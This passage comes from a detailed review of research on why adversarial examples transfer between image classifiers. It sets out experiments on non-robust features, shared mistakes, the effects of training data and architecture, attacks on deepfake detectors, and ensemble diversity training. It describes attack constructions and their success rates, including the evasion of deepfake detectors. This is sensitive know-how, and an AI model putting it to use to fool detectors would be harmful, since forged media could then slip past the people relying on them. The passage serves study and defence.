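They did this on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine kinds of animal. On CIFAR-10, they limited the change to each picture to 0.5 in the Euclidean norm, or about 2.3 brightness levels per colour value if spread evenly. They chose each target class at random in one version, and in the other they gave every picture of one class the label of the next class in the list. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

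| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, labels shifted by one class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The scores on Restricted ImageNet are harder to judge because 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes that dataset draws on are dogs. If the test pictures keep those proportions, a network that always predicted "dog" would score 58%, although nothing obvious in the altered training sets would lead it to do so.

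With random labels, the visible content of the pictures is almost useless for predicting the new label, although the perturbation may slightly strengthen visible features of the target class. The shifted labels remove this concern. A network could fit them perfectly from visible content alone, by learning to give dogs the next label in the list, but it would then get ordinary pictures wrong. The new network gave ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures the correct label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label only 16.2% of the time, so it relied more on the perturbations than on the visible content.

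As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations on an adversarially trained network. A new network trained on the resulting shifted-label pictures gave the correct label for only 5.8% of ordinary pictures, and the shifted label for 65.5%. A network trained with random labels reached 25.2% accuracy, well above chance, which suggests that some visible features leak into the perturbations. But leakage is unlikely to account for the much higher scores in the main experiment.

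The new network could classify ordinary test pictures, which had no perturbations. It couldn't have done this if it had learned only quirks of the first ResNet-50, so the patterns must also occur in real pictures and predict their labels. The network trained with random labels also scored 55% on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected separately, and the one trained with shifted labels scored 44%.

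Ilyas and colleagues also tried removing the fragile patterns. They started from a randomly chosen picture and changed it until it produced the same response in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network as a given training picture did. This should keep the features that the adversarially trained network uses and make all others useless for predicting the label. A network trained in the ordinary way on these new pictures classified 85.4% of ordinary test pictures correctly. When attacks could change each test picture by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.25, it still classified 48.2% correctly, compared with 4.5% for a network trained on normal CIFAR-10.

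Changing only the pictures therefore removed part of the vulnerability, but far from all of it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the construction in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* and tested the result with AutoAttack. Accuracy fell to 12.4% under perturbations of up to 4/255 in the maximum norm.

### A perturbation as a sum of training pictures

It may seem odd that something resembling noise can teach a network to recognise cats. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that it can happen in a simple case. They consider a network with one hidden layer, two classes, and N training pictures that are nearly perpendicular to one another. After long training, such a network makes the same decisions as a linear classifier with the weights

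w = λ₁y₁x₁ + λ₂y₂x₂ + … + λ_N y_N x_N

where xₙ is a training picture, yₙ is its label (+1 or −1) and each λₙ is a positive number. To push a picture towards the label t, an attacker with a Euclidean budget of ε adds

ε · t · w / ‖w‖

so the perturbation is itself a sum of all the training pictures, with those of one class added and those of the other subtracted.

Suppose a second network learns from the altered pictures with the target labels tₙ. If all the λs are equal, its weights are proportional to

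(t₁x₁ + … + t_N x_N) + N · ε · w / ‖w‖

The second part follows because each tₙ appears twice, once in the perturbation and once as the label, and tₙ² is always 1. When the target labels are random, the terms in the first part have random signs and largely cancel. The terms in the second part all point along w, the first network's weights. With enough training pictures, the second network therefore classifies most new pictures the same way as the first. The exceptions are mainly pictures that closely resemble a few of the training pictures.

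Real datasets don't meet the condition that pictures be nearly perpendicular. CIFAR-10 pictures have 3,072 colour values, so at most 3,072 of them could be exactly perpendicular to one another, and the training set has 50,000. The same group dropped this condition in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), which covers any dataset but assumes a very wide hidden layer. The perturbation for a picture xₙ is again parallel to a weighted sum of the training pictures, plus a small remainder. In the simplest case the sum is

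y₁Φ(xₙ, x₁)x₁ + … + y_N Φ(xₙ, x_N)x_N

where Φ is a positive number that depends on the two pictures and the activation function.

The starting weights don't appear in this sum. So when the sum is much larger than the remainder, two such networks trained on the same data from independent starting weights would have nearly the same perturbation for the same picture. Training on the same data would then be enough to align the two networks, whereas the gradients of the untrained random networks studied by Bartlett and colleagues are unrelated.

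The proof covers a much simpler case than real image networks, with only two classes and one hidden layer, and assumes that the weights hardly change during training. The required width grows with the square of the number of input values, which would mean millions of hidden units for CIFAR-10. However, about 100 were enough in Kumano and colleagues' experiments on artificial data. We can also learn little about architecture from the theory, because both networks have the same simple design.

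### Five architectures and one source network

The relabelling experiment shows that a network can learn from another network's perturbations when it has little else to learn from, but not that normally trained networks rely on the same patterns. To test whether they do, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted-label pictures they had made with a ResNet-50 and measured each one's accuracy on ordinary pictures. They also measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled normally trained networks with the same five architectures.

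Architectures that learned more from the relabelled pictures tended to be easier to fool with adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50. The same was true of targeted attacks, so general fragility is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

However, with only five points, even a sample correlation of 0.9 could plausibly come from a true correlation anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.99. One unusual architecture could create or hide the pattern.

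Differences in training data also can't explain why the five architectures differed, because all the normally trained networks learned from the same pictures. Architecture must account for much of the difference, perhaps along with training settings that suited some designs better than others. Ortega Caro and colleagues' experiment with added signals showed the same effect. The five-architecture test supports the idea that adversarial examples transfer because both networks have learned the same patterns, but how many of these patterns two networks share may depend on their architecture.

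### Perturbations that teach other networks nothing

Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples don't work this way. The aim was to find perturbations that fool one network and no others. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the source network, and ten more from different starting weights. The attack changes the picture x to lower

L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y) over the ten other networks

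where f is the source network, t the target label, fᵢ one of the other networks and y the correct label. The first term pushes the source network towards the wrong label, while the second keeps the other ten on the correct one.

Nakkiran then tested the examples on a newly trained ResNet-18 and repeated the relabelling experiment with shifted labels. The table compares the results for this attack and ordinary PGD, as percentages. The last two columns show how a network trained on the relabelled pictures classified ordinary ones.

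| Attack and budget | Success on source network | New network gives target label | Correct label after relabelled training | Shifted label after relabelled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's attack, 8/255 | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| PGD, 2.5 in the Euclidean norm | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's attack, 2.5 in the Euclidean norm | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

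The new attack fooled the source network almost every time, but its examples hardly transferred to other networks. A network trained on these examples learned to rely on the visible content and predicted the shifted label. A network can therefore have many weak directions that other networks don't share, even networks with the same architecture and training data.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also see the result as support for their account of transfer, since a new network couldn't learn from the perturbations that didn't transfer. When they added Nakkiran's dataset to their plot of the five architectures, it fell close to the existing trend.

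I think that's a reasonable reply, but

 the failure to learn may be partly built into the attack. Its second term does more than leave out the target class's common patterns, because it also rewards perturbations that strengthen the correct class's patterns. In the relabelled set those patterns appear with the shifted label, so a network that learned them would give the wrong answer on ordinary pictures. All the networks were also ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, so the common directions that the attack avoids could come from the architecture, the data or both.

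The PGD rows also qualify Ilyas and colleagues' result. At 8/255, the network trained on ordinary PGD examples gave the shifted label more often than the correct one, so networks don't always rely more on faint patterns than on visible content.

Nakkiran also built a dataset that has no fragile patterns to learn in any ordinary sense. Each picture is nearly all black (−1) or all white (+1), with pixel noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every value. But when a ResNet-18 had fitted 99.9% of 10,000 training pictures, including the mislabelled ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to reverse its answer on almost every test picture. The network had been robust after one pass through the data, but overfitting to noise made it vulnerable. Nakkiran didn't test whether two networks trained this way would fail on the same perturbations.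 Superposition, in which a network uses overlapping directions to represent more features than it has dimensions, could also cause weakness without any fragile pattern in the data.

### When two networks make the same mistake

If adversarial examples transfer through learned patterns, the two networks should often give the same wrong label. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* found this among ImageNet's thousand labels. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) later studied it in more detail on three ten-class datasets. They kept only examples that fooled the source network and recorded whether the victim network gave the correct label, the source's wrong label (a same mistake) or another wrong label (a different mistake).

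In one CIFAR-10 test, when the same attack fooled two networks, they usually gave the same wrong label. A targeted attack designed on ResNet-18 fooled that network on 4,586 of 5,000 pictures. VGG-16 misclassified 676 of these, and in 426 cases (63%) it gave the same wrong label as ResNet-18. If VGG-16's errors had been spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, that share would have been 11%. The researchers chose the target classes at random, so the usual confusions between similar classes, such as cats and dogs, can't explain the difference.

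Networks also made the same mistakes much more often than chance would predict on a set of 100 aircraft types. When VGG-16 misclassified images from targeted attacks on ResNet-18, it gave the same wrong label as ResNet-18 about 6% to 10% of the time, compared with about 1% for random errors.

Across pairs of networks, the same-mistake rate and the overall transfer rate had a correlation above 0.99. Some correlation is expected, because same mistakes make up most of the errors that the transfer rate includes. Both rates were higher within an architecture family, although all the networks in each comparison had learned from the same dataset.

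Even very similar networks sometimes made different mistakes on the same attacked picture. On STL-10, a set of somewhat larger pictures, this happened in around 20% of cases under a one-step targeted attack, when the two networks had the same architecture and starting weights and differed only because of randomness during training, such as the order of the pictures. Larger perturbations caused more shared mistakes but didn't reduce the number of different ones.

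Waseda and colleagues suggest that one perturbation can contain fragile patterns of several classes. An altered cat might contain some patterns typical of dogs and others typical of frogs. A network that relies more on the first will answer "dog", and one that relies more on the second will answer "frog". To test this, they attacked two networks at once, pushing each towards a different label by lowering

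L(F₁, x, t₁) + L(F₂, x, t₂)

They then made two training sets from the same altered pictures, one with the labels t₁ and one with the labels t₂. If new networks could learn to classify ordinary pictures from either set, the perturbations had to contain useful patterns of both classes.

This mostly worked. When the attacked pair was two ResNet-18s with the same starting weights, new networks trained on the first set of labels scored 50% to 54% on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, and those trained on the second set scored about 59%. When the pair was a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16, a new VGG-16 trained on the labels meant for VGG-16 scored 71.0%, but a new ResNet-18 trained on the same labels scored only 10.2%, which is about chance. That could mean that the two architectures use different patterns, or that this one training run failed, since no other combination scored so low.

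The researchers designed these perturbations to make the two networks give different answers, so the test shows that different patterns can cause different mistakes, but not that they usually do. Waseda and colleagues leave open whether other mechanisms contribute.

Waseda and colleagues also expected different mistakes to become rarer when an attack targets patterns that several networks use. When they added DenseNet-121 as a second source network, VGG-16's same mistakes rose from 426 to 842, and its different mistakes fell from 250 to 216. But the new attack fooled ResNet-18 on fewer pictures, only 3,012. As a share of the examples that fooled ResNet-18, same mistakes rose from 9% to 28%, and different mistakes also rose slightly, from 5.5% to 7.2%. The second source network increased agreement, but it didn't make different mistakes rarer by their own measure.

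### Fragile parts of visible features

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many fragile patterns are small parts of things people can also see, as the texture of a dog's nose is part of a dog. If so, robust and non-robust features would be entangled rather than separate.

In one experiment, researchers trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 pictures relabelled, following Ilyas and colleagues, so that only fragile features would be useful. They then tested these networks on pictures rebuilt to contain only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, accuracy should have been no better than chance (10%). Networks trained with random labels scored 21% to 23%. Those trained with shifted labels, which guard against leaked visible features, scored only 11% to 14%. The evidence was clearer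 on a set of pictures of nine kinds of animal, where a smaller ResNet trained with shifted labels scored 22% to 24%, against 11% for chance.

Entanglement fits the claim that fragile patterns come from the data, but it also suggests why networks might share only some of them. Many small details can identify a dog, and two networks could reach the same accuracy by relying on different ones. Springer and colleagues tested this by rebuilding the CIFAR-10 test pictures to contain only the features used by one ordinary ResNet-50. Another ordinary ResNet-50 classified 58.3% of these correctly, compared with 94.1% of the original pictures. When the features came from a ResNet-50 with slight adversarial training, the score rose to 79.9%. Adversarial examples made on such slightly robust networks also transfer better.

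Even with the same architecture and training data, two ordinary networks seem to only partly share their fragile features. The exact scores are hard to interpret because each rebuilt picture starts as an unrelated photograph, and it stays closer to that photograph when the features come from an ordinary network. The leftover content may cause errors in the second network and make the overlap look smaller than it is.

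### Networks with a different training goal

All these networks learned to predict labels. Li and colleagues asked whether the fragile patterns are also useful to networks trained for other tasks. They rebuilt CIFAR-10 to contain only the features an ordinary classifier uses, then trained networks on it in four ways: predicting labels, matching altered versions of the same picture (contrastive learning), filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise (a diffusion model). To compare the networks, they trained a linear classifier on each one's internal features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with ordinary pictures.

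The lowest of the four ratios was 0.31 for non-robust features and 0.79 for robust ones. Guessing would give a little over 0.1. On TinyImageNet, non-robust features preserved 65% of normal accuracy for networks trained with labels, but only 14% for the diffusion model. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one training method rather than real features of the pictures.

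That conclusion depends on what counts as a real feature. A pattern only a few brightness levels strong does little to help a network fill in patches or remove noise, even if it predicts the label perfectly. Two classifiers can still share a weakness to such a pattern, because it only has to be useful for classification.

Adversarial examples transferred well between a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception-v3, all trained on labels. They transferred poorly between networks with different training goals, including a supervised and a contrastive ResNet. In this comparison, the training goal mattered more than the architecture. Well-known ImageNet classifiers share both their training images and their training goal, so their shared vulnerability could require either or both.

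However, the networks differed in more than their training goal. The patch-filling network was a vision transformer, and the diffusion model had yet another design. On CIFAR-10, the supervised networks trained for 50 passes through the data and the others for 1,000 or 2,000. Li and colleagues describe the supervised and contrastive networks as both using ResNet-50, but their list of settings gives ResNet-18 for contrastive learning.

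The choice of attack also explained some of the gap. In a separate CIFAR-10 test at 4/255, an attack on the full contrastive objective lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. Without the random picture alterations and extra layers used in contrastive training, the attack lowered it to 59.8%. A simpler attack, which pushed the network's internal features away from those of the original picture, lowered it to 33.2%. A direct attack on the classification loss left accuracy at 0.8%. The training goal therefore still made a large difference, though less than the first attack suggested.

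## What happens when the networks are trained on different data?

If two networks fail on the same images because they learned the same fragile patterns from the same pictures, training them on different pictures should make adversarial examples transfer less often. Networks trained on far more data avoid many of the shared failures on ordinary photographs, but they also differ from older networks in other ways. A cleaner test changes the training pictures and little else. This is hard to do because two sets of photographs can contain the same patterns even if they share no pictures, and the networks may have started from the same pretrained weights.

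### Two halves of one dataset

"Intriguing properties of neural networks", the 2013 paper that first described adversarial examples in deep networks, also reported the first test of this kind. The researchers split MNIST's 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained three small, fully connected networks. Two learned from the first half, one with hidden layers of 100 and 100 units and the other with 123 and 456. The third also had 100 and 100 units but learned from the second half.

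For each network, they searched for the smallest changes that would make it mislabel the pictures, then tried the altered pictures on the other two. They repeated the test with the changes enlarged to a typical size of about 25 brightness levels. The table gives each network's error rate on pictures altered to mislead another network, with one figure for each direction of transfer.

| Difference between the two networks | Smallest changes | Enlarged changes |
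|---|---|---|
| Layer widths | 26.2% and 6.3% | 98% and 96% |
| Training half | 5.9% and 8.2% | 43% and 27% |
| Both | 5.1% and 8.2% | 22% and 50% |

Random noise of either size caused errors on less than 3% of pictures, which is close to the networks' ordinary error rate. So networks trained on different halves shared some vulnerability, but much less than networks trained on the same half. With the enlarged changes, training on a different half cut the average error rate from 97% to 35%. Also changing the layer widths made no further difference, although this is a very small change in architecture.

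The networks had fitted their own training halves perfectly, so their weights probably reflected individual digits as well as general patterns. That would explain why training on different samples reduced transfer. The remaining transfer makes sense because both halves come from the same distribution. If a pattern distinguishes two classes correctly 52% of the time across all the digits people might write, it will usually do so between 51.4% and 52.6% of the time in a random sample of 30,000, so a network can learn it from either half.

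Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the transfer of adversarial examples between networks trained on different sets to the networks' nearly linear behaviour. Linear classifiers trained on separate halves of a dataset would learn similar weights, so they would be vulnerable to similar perturbations. Because both halves contain the same patterns, splitting a dataset doesn't test what happens when the patterns differ.

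### Bing, Google and three architectures

Alecci, Conti and colleagues collected two datasets for each of three tasks in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023), one from Bing's image search and one from Google's. The tasks were telling bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. They removed duplicates within each dataset, discarded mislabelled and low-quality pictures by hand, and kept 5,000 pictures of each class, 3,500 of them for training.

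They then trained AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-11 on every dataset at four class balances, from equal numbers of each class to one picture of the first for every four of the second. This gave 24 networks per task, or 72 in all. They ran seven attacks on each network and tested the resulting pictures on all 24 networks for the same task. They also tried six simple changes that don't depend on any network, such as blurring the picture or covering part of it with a black square. The whole experiment came to 12,960 tests.

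The source and victim networks could match or differ in image source, architecture and class balance, giving eight conditions. The paper plots the success rates in bar charts and describes the main pattern in the text. The table summarises that pattern for the seven attacks, combining the class balances.

| | Same architecture | Different architectures |
|---|---|---|
| **Same image source** | High success | Much lower success, often close to none |
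| **Different image sources** | Still high, with some loss | Much lower success, often close to none |

For men and women, the strongest attack was TI-FGSM, a version of FGSM whose perturbations are meant to keep working when the picture shifts slightly, which helps them transfer. It succeeded almost every time in four of the eight conditions, presumably the four in which the architecture matched.

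Simple image changes, such as a blur or a black square, serve as a rough control for image damage. They beat the computed attacks in 261 of 1,008 comparisons across the three tasks, mostly when the architectures differed. An attack that does no better than these changes is poor evidence that the networks share a weak direction.

*DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on the same three tasks, tested nine ways of hardening the networks, most of them forms of adversarial training, and recorded every case in which the hardened network was easier to fool than the ordinary one. Nearly three quarters of these failures involved attacks that had originally succeeded less than 20% of the time, so the failures are a rough sign of where attacks transferred badly. Pairs with different architectures made up 67% of the tests but 81% of the failures, while pairs with different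 image sources made up 50% of the tests and 48% of the failures. By this measure, attacks were about equally likely to be weak whether or not the image sources matched.

The image source did matter for one task. Marchiori and colleagues describe the networks that classified images of men and women as particularly sensitive to a change of source. This task was also the hardest, and attacks transferred best in it.

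### Did the networks really learn from different data?

These results seem to favour architecture over data, but the networks probably shared most of their training data. Alecci and colleagues describe their three architectures as models for fine-tuning, which means further training a network that has already learned another task. They followed PyTorch's documentation, and Marchiori and colleagues also fine-tuned the same architectures. Inkawhich's PyTorch tutorial, *Finetuning Torchvision Models*, uses the same versions of ResNet, AlexNet and VGG, all pretrained on ImageNet. All 72 networks therefore very likely started from ImageNet weights.

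ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs, while each network's Bing or Google set had at most 7,000. Networks fine-tuned on different sets would therefore have learned mostly from the same ImageNet pictures. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but it may leave many of the fragile patterns learned from ImageNet in place, especially in early layers.

Pretraining also complicates the comparison of architectures. Two ResNet-18s can start from the same pretrained weights, but a ResNet-18 and a VGG-11 can't. If Alecci and colleagues used the standard pretrained weights, every pair with the same architecture also had identical starting weights. The large gap between the two columns of the table could then come from the architecture, the starting weights or both. Hwang and colleagues' ResNet-50s started from different random weights and still shared most of their adversarial examples, so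 a high transfer rate doesn't require identical starting weights, though they could raise it.

The Bing and Google pictures may also overlap. Both search engines index the same web, and Alecci and colleagues describe removing duplicates only within each dataset. Even without overlap, searching for cats on both engines is likely to return similar kinds of photographs.

The paper's separate analysis of the image source is also inconclusive, because it compares attacks from Bing-trained networks on Google-trained ones with attacks in the opposite direction, rather than comparing matched with mismatched sources. For men and women, attacks on the Google-trained networks worked better, but those networks were also less accurate, so they may have been easier to fool. For cats and dogs, the distributions of success rates were almost the same, yet the paper reports a statistically significant difference,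 so the two tasks may have been mixed up in the text.

Class balance also affected how well attacks transferred, but a shared weakness isn't needed to explain this. When the victim network was trained on four pictures of women for every picture of a man, attacks on pictures of men worked regardless of the balance in the source network's training data. Attacks on pictures of women were much harder to transfer. A network trained on so few men is probably biased towards the label "woman", so almost any disturbance could push a picture of a man across the decision boundary.

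Alecci and colleagues also allowed large perturbations. They tuned each attack for the highest success on the source network, with budgets of up to 0.3 (about 77/255), as long as the altered images kept a minimum similarity to the originals. The low success between architectures is more striking given such large budgets, but where attacks did succeed, damage to the images may have helped.

To separate the causes, researchers would have to train all the networks from random weights, remove duplicates across the two sources and compare pairs that differ in only one respect. Alecci and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that fine-tuning on different pictures does little to protect a network from attacks made using another copy of the same pretrained architecture. This matters in practice because many image classifiers are fine-tuned from a few public sets of weights.

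### Deepfake detectors tested on new faces

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, applied the same scheme to five networks that tell real faces from forged ones. They kept the classes balanced and tested all four conditions in which data and architecture match or differ, with a budget of 9/255. Besides PGD and FGSM, they used FPBA, which works on both the pixels and the frequencies of a picture. The table gives the percentage of altered pictures that the detectors misclassified.

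| Condition | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same detector, familiar dataset | 99.6 | 71.7 | 85.8 |
| Different detector, familiar dataset | 89.8 | 56.5 | 59.9 |
| Same detector, new dataset | 65.1 | 48.4 | 45.5 |
| Different detector, new dataset | 66.7 | 49.2 | 51.5 |

The experiment can't show how different training data affect transfer, because all five detectors learned from the same dataset, FaceForensics++, whose fakes come from four forgery methods. The "new dataset" rows change only the images under attack, which come from Celeb-DF. Changing these images appears to reduce transfer more than changing the architecture does.

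The rates on the new faces are hard to interpret because they count every wrong answer, including those the detector would have given without an attack, and the detectors were much less reliable on Celeb-DF. Without an attack, a detector rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random real face about 95% of the time on FaceForensics++ and 80% of the time on Celeb-DF. Even guessing at random between real and fake would give a 50% error rate.

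All three attacks fooled a detector slightly more often with examples made on other detectors than with examples made on the detector itself. An attack that precisely targeted the detector's weak directions should do the opposite. When Serrano and colleagues trained the detectors on PGD examples from several designs, the average success rate of attacks from other detectors fell from 68.7% to 14.4% on FaceForensics++, but only from 55.8% to 54.1% on Celeb-DF. Both results suggest that many of the errors on the new faces may have little to do with the perturbation.

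The figures for the familiar dataset are more useful. PGD examples fooled detectors of a different design 89.8% of the time, although Alecci and colleagues found that attacks mostly failed between architectures. The detectors had all learned to find traces of the same four forgery methods, and these traces can be so faint that a small perturbation could easily hide or imitate them, whatever the detector's design. That would fit the account based on non-robust features, but without a noise control we can't tell how much of the 89.8% is due to detectors that also fail under random noise.

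### Paintings, cartoons and unknown tasks

In 2019, Muzammal Naseer and colleagues trained a generator, a network that produces perturbations for new pictures without a separate search for each one. According to Alecci and colleagues, perturbations learned this way from paintings, cartoons or medical images also worked against networks that classify ImageNet photographs.

Such an attack involves two sets of training data, one for the generator and one for the source classifier. The generator learns to alter each picture in its set so that the source classifier, which is already trained and stays fixed, misclassifies it. The gradients that train the generator come from that classifier. Training the generator on paintings, for example, doesn't change the source classifier. If the source classifier and the victim were both trained on ImageNet, they still share all their training data.

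In that case, successful transfer shows that the networks' weak directions don't depend much on what the picture contains, as universal perturbations had already suggested. Testing the explanation based on shared data requires training the source classifier itself on different pictures.

The Beyond ImageNet Attack, which Zhang, Li and Chen presented with colleagues in 2022, works in the other direction. The attacker knows only ImageNet and tries to fool classifiers for other, unknown tasks. These include coarse-grained tasks, with broad classes, and fine-grained tasks, with very similar classes such as species of bird. The attack trains a generator to disrupt low-level features, such as edges and textures, because these are useful for almost any visual task.

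The method improved on earlier attacks by up to 7.71% on average for coarse-grained tasks and 25.91% for fine-grained ones. This suggests that low-level features are a good target when the tasks differ. However, the figures only compare attacks with one another, so they don't show how much vulnerability the source and victim networks share.

One possible reason is that all photographs have similar edges and textures, so networks learn similar early layers from any large collection. Another is that fine-grained classifiers usually start from ImageNet weights because their own datasets are small. The source and the victim would then have similar early layers because both learned from ImageNet, even if their final tasks had nothing in common.

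### Source and victim with no labels in common

In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer …?*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) grouped 150 ImageNet labels into 30 broader classes, such as "spider" or "big cat". They trained the source networks on 15 of these classes and the victims on the other 15, so the two sides shared no training pictures or labels. The sources were a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, attacked together with a perturbation size of 16/255. The victims were two ResNets, a DenseNet, a VGG, a MobileNet and a ResNeXt (a close relative of ResNet).

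The source networks had no score for the target label, so Inkawhich and colleagues looked for a substitute among the source classes. They showed the victim network ordinary pictures from those classes and recorded its predictions. If it tended to classify lizards as snakes, they used "lizard" as the proxy for "snake" and altered pictures so that the source network would classify them as lizards.

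They compared two ways of doing this. One simply raised the source network's output for the proxy class. The other worked on several inner layers. For each layer, a small extra classifier estimated from the layer's response f whether the picture belonged to the proxy class. The attack then looked for a perturbation δ that raised the average, over these layers, of

p(proxy | f(x + δ)) + η · ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

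The first term makes the picture's features resemble those of the proxy class, and the second moves them away from those of the original picture. The constant η sets the balance between the two.

The researchers ran two tests and divided the classes differently in each. In the first, the source's classes and the victims' classes both included some kinds of dog, cat and vehicle. In the second, the source's classes included all the dogs and the victims' classes included all the cats, so the two sets had less in common. The table gives some of the results for the attack on inner layers, averaged over the six victims.

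| Test | Proxy class at the source | Target class at the victim | Any wrong label | Target label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spaniels | Terriers or retrievers | 75.4% | 69.2% |
| 1 | Small vehicles | Large vehicles | 75.8% | 65.3% |
| 1 | Lizards | Snakes | 69.8% | 56.5% |
| 1 | Boats | Large vehicles | 59.9% | 2.1% |
| 2 | Trains | Large vehicles | 60.8% | 44.8% |
| 2 | Insects | Spiders | 55.7% | 44.4% |
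| 2 | Spaniels | House cats | 59.7% | 22.5% |
| 2 | Fruit | Fungi | 51.7% | 5.6% |

If the victims' errors had been spread evenly over the 14 wrong labels, a 60% error rate would have produced any one target label about 4% of the time. The best pairs produced the target label far more often. Separately trained networks can therefore share weak directions, and even connect them with related labels, without sharing any training pictures. These were favourable cases, though, because the researchers tested only pairs of classes that one victim, the VGG, often confused.

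The attack on the source's output worked much less well. In the first test, it produced the target label at most 13.8% of the time on average, even for the best pair. Inkawhich and colleagues had expected this, because such an attack follows the source's decision boundaries, and a boundary between lizards and fish is of little use for attacking a network that has learned neither class.

Transfer was lower when the classes had less in common. Across all pairs, the average targeted success of the attack on inner layers was 33% in the first test and 21% in the second. Untargeted errors fell less, from 63% to 54%. The architectures were the same in both tests, so the difference must come from the classes and their pictures. This is what the shared-data explanation predicts. However, the tests used mostly different pairs, and some target classes may be easier to imitate. Only two pairs appeared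 in both tests, and their targeted success was low both times: boats with large vehicles, and musical instruments with clothing.

The victims' architecture seems to have mattered less than one might expect, since having a close relative among the sources didn't determine which victims failed most often. In the first test, VGG-19 gave the target label 38% of the time on average, although neither source was a VGG network. The rate was 39% for DenseNet-169, 32% for ResNet-34 and 27% for ResNet-152, all of which had a close relative among the sources. VGG-19 may have been more fragile in general, since it also made the most errors of any kind.

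On unaltered pictures, ResNet-34, DenseNet-169 and VGG-19 also tended to put the same unfamiliar classes under the same labels, so an attacker could probably use the confusions found in one victim to attack another. But a strong confusion didn't guarantee a successful attack. The victims often labeled boats as large vehicles, yet perturbations based on boats almost never produced that label. A network can confuse two classes because of large, visible features that a small perturbation can't easily imitate.

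The effect of a perturbation evidently also depends on what is already in the picture, even when the source and target classes stay the same. With "lizard" as the proxy, the victim networks labeled 84% of altered monkey pictures "snake", but only 32% of altered clothing pictures.

The two sides still had a good deal in common. All their pictures came from ImageNet, so they were similar kinds of photograph, labelled by the same procedure. Inkawhich and colleagues also point to features that related classes share. Beetles and spiders both have hard shells and thin, jointed legs, and lizards and snakes both have scales. A network can learn what scales look like from either animal, so removing a label from the training data doesn't remove all the patterns that go with it.

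In a further experiment, Inkawhich and colleagues used source networks trained on ImageNet, whose labels are mostly objects and animals, and victim networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs sorted into 365 kinds of scene. About ten labels occur in both datasets. The researchers tested eight pairs of identical labels, such as "volcano", and twelve pairs of related labels, such as "mountain tent" in ImageNet and "campsite" in Places365.

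The attack on inner layers made the victims give a wrong label 89% of the time for the first group and 84% for the second. They gave the target label 44% of the time for the first group and 26% for the second. So a matching label had little effect on how often the victims were wrong, but a large effect on how often they gave the target label. There was no noise control, so some of the untargeted errors may be due to image damage at 16/255, especially as many kinds of scene look alike.

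The targeted results are harder to dismiss. In the most successful pair of classes without a common label, the attack only made pictures look more like tents to the source networks, but the victim networks classified 59.5% of them as campsites. Tents are common in photographs of campsites, so the patterns that help an object classifier recognize tents should also help a scene classifier recognize campsites. The two datasets have different labels and were collected for different purposes, but their pictures show many of the same things.

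## Can networks with the same data and architecture be made to fail differently?

Adversarial examples transferred between Hwang and colleagues' ResNet-50s about 69% of the time when the networks differed only in their starting weights, and about 26% of the time when they differed in training regime. Some of those regimes also changed the data, so a cleaner test keeps the data and architecture fixed and deliberately trains the networks to have different weaknesses.

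A change in training can make a source network's adversarial examples fool more networks or make a victim network harder to fool, so a low transfer rate alone doesn't show that two networks have different weaknesses.

### Training networks on each other's weaknesses

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, trained groups of three, five or eight ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 so that each network would rely on different fragile patterns. They started with networks that had already learned from ordinary pictures, then repeated three steps for each batch:

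1. Choose a picture x, say of a cat, and an unrelated picture x₀, say of a dog.
2. For each network fⱼ, alter the dog picture slightly until one of the network's layers responds to it almost as it does to the cat.
3. Train all the other networks to label this altered picture "dog".

In the second step, the altered picture x′ⱼ is the picture z that minimises

‖fⱼˡ(z) − fⱼˡ(x)‖²

where fⱼˡ is the response of layer l, and no colour value in z may differ from x₀ by more than ε. The researchers picked a new layer at random for each pass through the data. In the third step, each network fᵢ learns to lower

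sum of L(fᵢ, x′ⱼ, y₀) over all the other networks j

where y₀ is the label "dog".

The altered picture still looks like a dog, but it contains fragile patterns that make fⱼ classify it as a cat. Another network that uses the same patterns will also classify it as a cat and get a high loss, so training pushes that network towards different patterns. Adversarial training would train fⱼ on its own altered pictures, which would discourage it from using any fragile patterns.

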